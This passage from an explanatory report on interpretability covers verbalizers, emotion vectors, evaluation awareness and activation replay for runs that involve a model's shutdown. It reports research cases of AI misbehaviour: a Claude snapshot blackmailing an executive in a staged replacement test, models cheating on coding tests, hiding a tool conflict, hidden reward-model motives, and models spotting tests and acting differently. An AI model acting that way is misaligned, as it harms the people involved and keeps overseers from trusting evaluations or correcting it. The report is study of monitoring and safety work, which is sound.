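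This is at least a fourfold improvement, although more than five in six audits still failed. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found. It mostly helped the auditor connect a habit it had already noticed, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, to the broader idea of reward-model bias. It didn't help when the auditor could search the documents that had implanted the motive, because a search for "reward model" found them almost immediately.

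### Invented details, layers and cost

An explanation of a couplet about a hungry rabbit included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare explanations with the texts that the target model had read. Claims about the general theme were right more often than those about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared only once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, even though the reconstruction score improved.

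The researchers also tried using the reconstructor to detect false claims. They deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual transcripts were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

These error rates cover only claims about the text, which an observer can check directly. But observers usually want a verbalizer for claims about the model, such as "the model expects the operator to replace it", and the researchers did not measure how often those are wrong. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's use of the method in shutdown tests and as a measure of evaluation awareness.

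The explanations also depend on which layer the verbalizer reads. In the auditing game, explanations from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias. Explanations from autoencoders for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not reward models. So if an explanation doesn't mention a motive, the observer may have read the wrong layer.

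The verbalizer takes more compute than a probe because it is a full language model and generates about 500 tokens for each activation it reads. Running it on every token of even one long transcript is therefore impractical, but an operator could use it as the second stage of a cascade, on a few tokens that a probe has flagged. Training also takes a lot of compute: for Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

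### Does the description come from the activation?

Even an accurate description may add nothing if the observer could have written it from the transcript. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalizers provide privileged information, meaning information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model.

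Li and colleagues began with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Pan and colleagues had used such questions as evidence for LatentQA, which beat linear probes on them by an average of 32.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B the input text and the question, but no activations. It got 64 percent right, the same as LatentQA. Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model without special training, got 38 percent.

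Next, they trained a separate model to recover the input text from the activations, and gave only this recovered text to the ordinary Llama, which did about as well as LatentQA on most of the question sets. A verbalizer could therefore answer these questions by recovering the text and using its own general knowledge. This doesn't prove that it does, but it makes a good score on such questions weak evidence of privileged information.

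In their most revealing experiments, the researchers trained the target model on biographies of invented people, so that it knew things the verbalizer didn't. In the first version, each person's characteristics fitted the associations of their name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the characteristics among the people. In the third, they invented both the people and the characteristics. The table shows how often each method named the right country, in percent.

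| Biographies the target learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristics fit the names | 36 | 17 | 72 |
| Characteristics shuffled | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Names and characteristics invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LatentQA does well only when a name alone is enough for a good guess. In the shuffled version, the verbalizer's answers matched the original, stereotypical characteristics better than the ones the target model had learned.

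Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, so that the verbalizer was trained on the invented facts and the target wasn't. A faithful description of the target's activations would not have included these facts, but LatentQA gave answers that matched them for 12 to 45 percent of questions, depending on the topic. Some may have matched by chance, since the larger dataset the researchers built to train the verbalizer had at most ten possible answers per topic.

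These experiments used models with about 8 billion weights and did not include natural language autoencoders. They also do not undermine Pan and colleagues' persona test, because the text GPT-4 received did not include the hidden instruction. But an operator with the full transcript, including hidden instructions, would already know the persona.

### How far the autoencoder answers the objection

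Reconstruction scores of 0.6 to 0.8 show that the explanations depend on the activations. If the verbalizer ignored the activation and wrote from general knowledge, the reconstructor could not tell one activation from another, and the score would stay near zero. However, a description of the input text also helps to rebuild the activation, so an explanation can score high without adding anything to the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all of their benchmark tasks too.

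The auditing game is better evidence, because the fictional Oxford study did not appear in the autoencoder's training texts, and the explanations mentioned it even on generic prompts. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study, and the mentions might have come from there rather than from the activations, as in Li and colleagues' reversed experiment.

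This is acceptable for an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but not for someone observing a single run, because the verbalizer's output might include a motive that was inactive in that run. The difference between layers is some evidence against this worry. If the verbalizer were only repeating what it had learned, the output of the later layer's autoencoders should have included reward models too.

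A cleaner test uses a verbalizer that could not have learned the target's secret in training. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes verbalizers trained on four base models and applied unchanged to versions of those models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizers' explanations contained the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, but the verbalizers may have inferred a word such as "moon" from the hints.

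Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead verbalized the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tried. If both models process the same text, subtracting one set of activations from the other should remove much of what they share, including most of the information about the text. This makes it harder to explain the result as the verbalizer reading the hints.

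The best support for an explanation comes from methods that don't rely on the verbalizer. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's explanations suggested that the model had computed the answer before it called the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature in the activations contributed to an output, supported this.

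Researchers can also edit an explanation and use it for steering. In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, which turned z into z′, and used the reconstructor R to calculate

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

Adding a multiple of Δ to the activation at a single token made odd answers more common, and it worked better than adding a random vector. This suggests the explanation had captured something that influenced the answer. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

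Each of these checks supports one explanation of one behaviour. They don't give an error rate that an observer could apply to a new explanation.

### What a model can put into words

A verbalizer describes a model's activations from outside. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, investigates the related question of which of its own representations a model can report. The research mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

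They developed a method called the Jacobian lens. Suppose someone slightly changes one number in an activation h at some layer. The change affects the last layer at that token and at later ones, and so makes some words more likely and others less. The researchers calculated these effects for every number in h and averaged them over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

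Multiplying h by the matrix J and then applying the model's usual conversion from vectors to token scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one text. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers includes "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

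An activation's J-space component is the part that a small number of these word directions can account for. To test its role, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the concept vector for each possible answer into its J-space component, which had only about 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space components of two concepts moved the substitute into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainders at the same strength. The smaller effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

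Much of what the model does doesn't depend on this reportable part. In one experiment, researchers showed it a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". Asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, so it was using the reportable version of the language only for some tasks.

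In another experiment, the model continued a text and broke its lines at about the right width, but the words from the lens did not include a line length. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared among those words. Removing the strongest J-space directions reduced accuracy on multi-step reasoning to near zero but barely affected simple classification.

A model's honest answer about what it is processing could therefore be incomplete. According to the paper, a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might also run outside the J-space. The lens is more likely to show a plan that requires the model to combine several facts than a habit that training has made automatic.

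The lens only has directions for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. A concept's absence from the list therefore doesn't prove that the model can't report it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) mentions that Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

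Information outside the J-space may still be readable by other means. A probe doesn't depend on the model being able to name the property. A natural language autoencoder reads the whole activation, and its reconstructions account for 60 to 80 percent of the variance, compared with less than 10 percent for the J-space. This comparison is rough because the measurements come from different models and layers, and because a reconstructor can infer some of the remaining variance from the subject of the text.

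Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether their method would detect information that a model cannot express. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when other techniques can detect it in the activations.

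## What have internals shown when a model expects to be shut down?

The best-documented cases come from safety tests at Anthropic in which a Claude model reads that it is about to be replaced. Nobody withdraws the model, and it "expects" a shutdown only in the sense that the text announces one and its activations reflect this. Researchers who read these activations with concept vectors found a representation associated with desperation, and strengthening it made blackmail much more common. Researchers also found signs, using natural language autoencoders, that the model suspected a test, which makes it hard to say what it would do if the shutdown were real.

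### Vectors for 171 emotion concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so a direction computed from these stories is less likely to detect only the word.

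The researchers then fed the stories back through the model and averaged the activations within each one, starting at the 50th token because the emotion should be apparent by then. The vector for an emotion e is

v(e) = average activation over the stories about e − average over all 171 emotions

Some of these vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations, found the directions along which these varied most, and removed those directions from every vector. A reading for "desperate" measures how strongly an activation points along the cleaned vector. Most readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

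The vectors respond to meaning as well as wording. In one check, a user reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and only the dose varied between messages. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading went up and the "calm" reading went down.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. Similar emotions again had similar vectors. The main axis along which the vectors differed ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and it correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude. An axis for the intensity of emotions appeared only in late layers and only when all 171 emotions were included, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

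This replication is evidence that the vectors describe how language models organise emotion concepts. It provides less evidence about behaviour, because Hollowell did not test steering or blackmail. Much of the structure was also present in the vectors the model looks up for each token before the first layer, so organising emotions this way doesn't require much processing.

### The replacement scenario

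In the blackmail test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. In the version with the most detailed results, Alex reads emails revealing that a new AI system will soon replace it and that Kyle Johnson, an executive with authority over the transition, is having an affair. The model can write out its reasoning before it acts. The test measures how often the model threatens to expose the affair.

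Sofroniew and colleagues used a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 saved before training had finished because, they write, the final snapshot was too aware of being evaluated to ever blackmail in this scenario. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the released model rarely blackmails, rather than never.

The researchers followed the "desperate" reading through one transcript from a related version of the test, in which Kyle is about to restrict Alex's capabilities. The reading was low while the model processed ordinary company news. It rose sharply when the model read an email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep his affair secret, and again when the model noted in its reasoning that it had seven minutes left. It stayed high while the model decided on blackmail, then fell when the model answered a friendly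 email from the chief executive. The threat was politely worded and deniable.

To check whether the representation influences the model's behavior, the researchers steered the model throughout the test. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is 5 percent as long as a typical activation at that layer. Steering changed the blackmail rate in the replacement scenario as follows.

| Steering, at strength 0.05 | Runs with blackmail |
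|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Anthropic's summary gives the 22 percent as a rate across a suite of scenarios, but the paper gives it as the rate for this scenario. The researchers used fifty runs per prompt elsewhere in the test. If each rate here also comes from fifty runs, chance is very unlikely to explain the rise from 22 to 72 percent. Zero cases in fifty runs would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

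Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, so the effect of "desperate" isn't simply that of any unpleasant emotion. Because such different vectors can lower the rate, a fall is weaker evidence about desperation than a rise. Steering away from "nervous" made blackmail more common, and the model's reasoning in those runs expressed few moral reservations.

Steering towards "angry" raised the blackmail rate at first and then lowered it. At high strength, the model told the whole company about the affair, which the researchers did not count as blackmail because it left Kyle no chance to secure the model's silence. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. An observer who counted only blackmail would miss these runs and could mistake the lower rate for better behaviour.

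A vector may influence a model without leaving a trace in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested the model on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated in about 5 percent of runs when steered strongly away from "desperate" and in about 70 percent when steered strongly towards it. In one example, the model steered towards "desperate" reasoned calmly and methodically, then wrote a program that exploited a pattern in the tests. Somebody with only the transcript would have had no reason to suspect that desperation was involved. However, the researchers had added the extra desperation themselves, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in unsteered runs.

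### One reading for fifty runs

Readings taken before a model has written anything are the most interesting for someone who wants a warning before it acts. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six variations of the blackmail prompt and ran each fifty times without steering. They took readings on the prompt, on the last token before the answer, and on the fixed opening of the model's reasoning. On prompts that led to more blackmail, the readings for "desperate" were already higher at all three places, and those for "calm" were lower.

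That last token seems to be informative more generally. In a separate test with eight prompts, emotion readings at that token correlated at 0.87 with the average readings over the first 20 tokens of the answer, compared with only 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The model has apparently begun to prepare the tone of its answer by the time it starts to write.

But the reading is identical for all fifty runs of a prompt, because the runs have the same weights and the same text up to that point, and therefore the same activations. They diverge only when the software draws different tokens. If a prompt leads to blackmail in 11 of 50 runs, no probe could distinguish those 11 from the other 39 at that stage.

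The experiment therefore has 300 runs but only six readings before the answer. More runs would make the blackmail rate for each prompt more precise, but the correlation would still rest on six points, so it would have to be above about 0.81 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The prompts may also differ in other ways. A tighter deadline, for instance, could raise both the reading and the blackmail rate without one causing the other. The case that desperation has an effect depends much more on the steering experiment than on this correlation.

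An operator might use such readings to rank prompts before the model has answered any of them, and give closer attention to the ones with high readings. To predict what the model will do in a particular run, the operator needs readings from after it has started writing. Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings averaged over the answers also rose with the amount of blackmail, but by then the model has often stated its plan in its reasoning.

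### What a "desperate" reading means

A high "desperate" reading shortly before a shutdown doesn't necessarily mean that the model is desperate about being shut down. The reading also rose at Kyle's email, where the person begging was Kyle. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors are mostly local, meaning they track whichever emotion is most relevant to the current or upcoming text. That emotion may be the user's, a story character's or Claude's. The same vectors work for conversations between "Person 1" and "Person 2", so they aren't specific to the assistant.

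The researchers also looked for a representation of a speaker's emotion that stays active throughout a conversation, even when the speaker is hiding it or talking about something else. They trained a probe to choose between 15 emotions in such dialogues. When a character had an emotion but discussed a neutral topic, the probe was right 39 percent of the time, compared with the 7 percent expected from guessing. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents contained little recognisable emotion, and the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

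This failure doesn't prove that no lasting state exists. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the keys and values for earlier tokens could hold the information, and that the model could retrieve it through attention when it becomes relevant. A probe that reads one token's activation at a time might then find nothing for long stretches.

The "desperate" vector can also be highly active in situations unrelated to shutdown. In one coding session, it became active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. Anthropic proposes monitoring emotion vectors as an early warning of misbehaviour. This general signal could catch problems that nobody has thought to list, but the coding session suggests that it would also raise alarms over tight token budgets. Neither the paper nor the summary gives a false-alarm rate.

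Training affects the readings too. The researchers asked the model, before and after it was trained as an assistant, how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic might stop offering it. Just before the answer, the reading for "brooding" was much higher in the trained model than in the earlier version, and those for "cheerful" and "self-confident" were much lower. The earlier version wrote that it would accept the decision, while the trained model wrote that there was something unsettling about becoming obsolete. The question was the same, so the difference comes from what training taught the model about how Claude responds. A reading taken before a real retirement would also partly reflect this training.

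It therefore helps to separate three claims that people easily run together when they hear of a "desperate" model:

- The model represents the concept of desperation at that point in the run. The checks on stories, documents and doses support this, although the label "desperate" comes from fiction that Claude wrote.
- The representation influences what the model does. The steering results support this for one early snapshot in the tests described above, where it was one influence among many.
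- The model wants to survive, or feels desperate. None of these experiments tested this.

A model that has learned how desperate characters talk can write like them whether or not it feels anything. The researchers got the model to write that its choice was between blackmail and death by subtracting the vector for "calm", which came from stories about calm characters. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for representations that affect behaviour as an emotion might, and they stress that this does not imply subjective experience.

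Wanting differs slightly from feeling because one could in principle test for it through behaviour alone. A model that wanted to keep running should try to do so in many situations and by different means, and should stop taking an action once it no longer helps. A change in the blackmail rate in one story is too narrow a result to show that a model wants to keep running.

### A forced choice between KEEP and STOP

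A much smaller experiment illustrates how little a model's choice about a shutdown may reveal about its motives. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) gave a small open-weight model short descriptions of shutdowns and two possible answers, KEEP, which left the process running, and STOP, which accepted the shutdown. The process was sometimes the model itself and sometimes a different process. Each question appeared twice, once with the answers in each order. The model only chose between the letters A and B, and its choice didn't affect any real process.

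The aim was to detect questions about shutdown and change KEEP answers to STOP, while leaving unrelated answers alone. A classifier read activations from three layers. On new types of scenario, it detected 72 of 96 shutdown questions and wrongly flagged 8 of 96 others. For the steering, Davaripour calculated how a small change to the activation h at one layer would alter the difference between the scores for the two answers:

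g = ∂(score for KEEP − score for STOP) / ∂h

The steering vector is the average of g over 24 training scenarios, scaled to a length of one. Subtracting it should make STOP more likely. If the classifier flagged a question and the model preferred KEEP, the system tried five steering strengths, from weakest to strongest, and accepted the first that changed the answer without shifting probability to tokens other than A and B.

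Steering rarely changed the model's answers. Among the questions where the classifier had correctly detected a shutdown and the model preferred KEEP, steering changed 2 of 39 answers in the validation set and 2 of 84 in the held-out set. All four questions were about the model's own shutdown, and in each the model already preferred STOP when the options appeared in the other order. Steering changed no answers to unrelated questions.

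The experiment adds little to the evidence that a representation of shutdown influences behaviour. Davaripour derived the vector from the answer scores, so it may not correspond to any concept of shutdown. The system also had up to five attempts at each question, and Davaripour acknowledges that only a comparison with the same number of attempts could separate the benefit of the vector from the benefit of trying several strengths.

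Davaripour also warns that KEEP and STOP are labels for behaviour in the task and do not imply that the model has a motive, an intention or a desire to preserve itself. In the held-out scenarios that the classifier detected, the model preferred KEEP in 51 of 76 presentations when the shutdown concerned another process, but in only 33 of 68 when it concerned the model itself. A drive for self-preservation should produce the opposite pattern. The preference for KEEP may depend more on the wording of the questions or the order of the answers.

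### Unspoken suspicion of a test

The emotion study could not use the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5 because that model recognised the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and the simplest sign of it is a statement in the chain of thought that the scenario may be a test. A model could also suspect a test without mentioning it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, to look for this in Claude Opus 4.6.

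In one example, from another version of the blackmail test, an engineer called Kyle is going to take the model offline. The model decided against blackmail. Its reasoning did not mention a test, but the explanations of its activations did, and one included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. Another language model labeled whether each explanation referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, they counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations, and their labels matched the language model's on 97 percent.

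By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in 16 percent of transcripts from an evaluation of whether it takes destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files. It did not express this awareness in any of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, the rate was 26 percent. In real conversations on Claude's website with users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data, the rate was below 1 percent, according to Anthropic. Two of 50 transcripts (4 percent) from the company's own use of Claude Code were flagged, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

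These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one token out of 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware. If the judge wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, independently each time, about 5 percent of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. The low rate in real conversations suggests that errors are rarer than this, at least for that kind of text. The rule can also miss brief suspicions. If 1 percent of a response's tokens showed signs of awareness, a random sample of 50 would include one of them only about 40 percent of the time.

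Something like this seems to have happened in the blackmail test, where the explanations showed awareness less often than the model stated it openly. Those statements filled only a small part of responses thousands of tokens long. But sampling doesn't fully account for the gap, because the researchers found no sign of awareness even in explanations of tokens right next to such statements. They conclude that the measure is useful for comparing tests or conditions, but that a rate of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time.

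The researchers could not check the measure against what the model really believed, so they tested whether it moved in the expected direction. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, for instance by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. They also steered the model towards and away from a vector for being tested, and the measure rose and fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried, including some where the model never mentioned a test.

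Neither check completely rules out that some of the recognition comes from the verbalizer. A realistic rewrite changes the text, so a verbalizer that can partly recover the text could classify the original as test-like on its own. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but the verbalizer may be able to read the added vector. Recognising a benchmark also differs from believing that one's actions have no consequences. One explanation counted as aware because it named the SWE-bench format, but a model could identify that format without any thought of being watched.

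Evidence from another method makes it less likely that the signal is only an artifact of the verbalizer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained linear probes to detect whether a model was under evaluation. In every model they studied, the best probe ranked a random evaluation example above a random example of something else more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe at 70% detects a real difference but is a poor guide to a single conversation. The models' internal representations, their statements and their responses to steering did not consistently match.

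### From staged shutdowns to real ones

The purpose of a staged shutdown is to predict what a model would do in a real one. As *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out, the inference becomes weaker if the model can tell the two apart and behaves differently. A simple formula shows by how much. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ the blackmail rate in those runs, and r₀ the rate in the others. The test then measures

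r = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

Suppose a model never blackmails when it recognises the test, does so 20 percent of the time when it doesn't, and recognises the test in 90 percent of runs (all invented figures). The measured blackmail rate is 0.1 × 20, or 2 percent, which is a tenth of the rate when the model takes the situation to be real. A researcher who knew how often the model recognised the test could correct for this, but the autoencoders don't provide that figure because their measure isn't calibrated. Looking only at runs without signs of awareness doesn't solve the problem either. In some of them the model will have had suspicions that the method missed, and these runs may differ from the others in other ways too.

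The correction also matters only if recognising a test changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used steering to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. This shows that the effect is possible in a model trained to have it. The same paper cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test.

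The error could also go in the other direction. A model that takes the emails for fiction might act as the rogue machine the plot seems to call for, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. This might explain some of the 22 percent in the early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, since the experiment doesn't establish that the snapshot took the emails to be real.

For the same reason, the fall from 22 percent in the early snapshot to almost nothing in the finished model is hard to interpret. Further training may have made the model less willing to blackmail, better at recognising the scenario, or both. The finished model's good behaviour in this test is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if the threat of replacement were believable and the compromising information were real. Comparisons within one model are more reliable. All the steering conditions used the same snapshot and scenario,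 so the large differences between them show that the vectors affect the model's behaviour in that scenario, whatever the true rate outside the test.

A model's internals before a real retirement would also look quite different from those in the studies above, because most of its runs in the preceding weeks would be about unrelated subjects. Unless a run's text mentions the retirement, or the model learned about it in training, there is no reason for the model's activations to represent the retirement. None of these studies took readings during an actual withdrawal, so no one knows what a normal "desperate" or "this is a test" reading would be then.

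According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

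## Must the observation happen before the shutdown?

An observer who took no readings during a run can often take them afterwards. Activations are the result of a calculation, and anyone with the same weights and the same tokens can do the calculation again. For the activation at layer l and token i,

h(l, i) = fₗ(W, x₁, …, xᵢ) + rounding error

where W stands for the weights and x₁ to xᵢ for the tokens so far. The random draws that picked the tokens don't appear in the formula, because the recorded tokens already contain their results. An approaching retirement could affect the activations only through the text or through earlier training, and a replay includes both.

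Of the four kinds of shutdown, only deleting the weights necessarily makes new readings impossible. After the other three, new readings depend on whether somebody kept the right text.

### How a replay works

The observer starts by rebuilding the exact sequence of tokens that the model processed. Besides the visible conversation, this sequence includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the tool descriptions, every tool result, the markers that separate speakers, and any reasoning that the user never saw. Saving token numbers is safer than saving text, because the same characters can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way.

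The sequence may also have changed during the run. When an agent's context fills up, its software may drop old tool results or replace them with a summary. If this happened at step 40, the observer needs one sequence for the steps before and another for the steps after.

The observer then loads the exact version of the weights. A product name can cover several versions, so Anthropic gives developers a dated name for Claude Sonnet 4.5, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The observer also needs the same number format, because some servers round the weights to save memory, and a replay with the unrounded weights would use a slightly different model.

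Next, the observer feeds the recorded tokens through the model. The model still computes probabilities for the next token at each position, but the software ignores them and supplies the recorded token. The model can process the recorded tokens in parallel, as it does with a prompt, so the replay usually takes much less time than the original run. Added software copies the activations from the layers the observer chooses.

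The ignored probabilities are a useful check. If the model assigns very low probabilities to its own recorded words, the observer probably has the wrong version of the model or is missing part of the context.

Replay has a big advantage over live observation because the observer can decide afterwards what to look for. Someone who learns of a new kind of misbehaviour in March can build a probe for it in April and apply it to runs from January.

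### What it costs to keep the text, the cache or the activations

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and uses vectors of 8,192 numbers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, and each head stores a key and a value, of 128 numbers each, for every token. At two bytes per number, a run of 100,000 tokens requires the following storage.

| What the operator saves | Bytes per token | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
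| Text | about 4 | 0.4 MB |
| Activation vector from one layer | 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 | 1.6 GB |
| KV cache | 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 | 33 GB |
| Activation vector from every layer | 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 | 131 GB |

The 131 GB of activations takes up about 330,000 times as much space as the text, and still leaves out the queries, the attention shares and the intermediate results inside each layer. A replay can recover all of these.

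Replaying a run requires the model's weights, which take up about 140 GB for a model of this size at two bytes per weight. That is roughly as much as the activations from one long run, but a single copy of the weights is enough to replay every run. For 1,000 runs of this length, the operator would have to store either 131 TB of activations or about 140 GB of weights and 0.4 GB of text.

### Why the numbers come out slightly different

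Replayed activations may not match the originals to the last digit. Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, argues in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that a model's results vary between identical requests mainly because the batch size varies. Software divides long sums among a graphics processor's cores in different ways depending on how many requests it is processing together, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Engineers often attribute the variation to the cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order.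 The paper argues that this explanation is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor gave exactly the same result every time.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and always took the most probable token. This produced 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 of the answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

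A replay adds another source of differences because it processes many tokens at once, whereas the original run generated its answer one token at a time, using cached keys and values from earlier tokens. Standard software may split the attention sums differently in these two cases. A different processor or software version can also change the result.

The Feynman test shows why it helps to feed the model the recorded tokens during a replay. In that test, a tiny numerical difference changed one word, so every later activation came from a different text. In a replay, the model receives the recorded word even if it would have produced another. Rounding differences still pass from layer to layer, and from earlier tokens to later ones through the keys and values, but they can't change the text.

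Evidence on how much difference remains comes from reinforcement learning, where one program writes answers and another recomputes the probabilities of the same tokens. Thinking Machines compared the two programs by their KL divergence,

KL = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

which is zero if the probabilities p and q are identical. In a stable training run it stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. For small differences, the KL divergence is about half the average squared difference between the logarithms of the probabilities, so 0.001 means that the probabilities typically differed by 4 or 5 percent.

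That figure comes from one fairly small model and concerns its output probabilities, so a probe's scores could shift by more or less. The observer can measure the shift by repeating the replay with different batch sizes. If the threshold is 3 and the scores range from 4.1 to 4.3, rounding doesn't affect the verdict. If they range from 2.9 to 3.1, the observer should treat the case as undecided. Mixture-of-experts models, such as Qwen3-235B, need extra care. They send each token to only a few of the many sub-networks in a layer, and when two sub-networks are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the token goes to.

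Software can remove the differences by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, and the KL divergence between the two matched programs stayed at zero. But it was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, another program for serving language models. An operator who wants exact replays has to use such software during the original run, because it can't remove rounding differences from a run that has already finished.

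### What a replay cannot restore

Missing text distorts a replay far more than rounding does. Through attention, the activations at each token depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so a missing system prompt can change the activations throughout the run. The observer could write a plausible substitute, but the readings would then describe a run that never took place. A gap late in the run is less serious because the replay is still sound up to the gap.

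Text may be missing because the operator didn't keep the chain of thought, or because the logs expired where no legal retention period applied. An agent may also have overwritten its own notes. If no tool call recorded the old version, nobody can put it back into the context of the run that read it.

A replay doesn't need the websites, files and other agents that the original run interacted with, provided the record includes everything the tools returned. But it can only follow the path that the original run took. If an observer subtracts the "desperate" vector at token 5,000 to see whether an agent would still have sent a threatening email, the agent might open a file that it didn't open before, and the record contains no result for that. The observer would then have to rebuild or simulate the agent's surroundings, and the model might recognise the simulation as a test.

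Weights are useful only to someone who can run them. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for instance, outside investigators could not query a research model because access to it was restricted.

A replay also comes too late to stop an agent from acting. If an agent starts to plan blackmail, a live probe gives the operator a chance to end the run before the agent sends the threat. Live readings are also necessary if the operator is about to delete the weights or has promised not to keep the text. In most other cases, keeping complete token records is a better use of money than storing activations.

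### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

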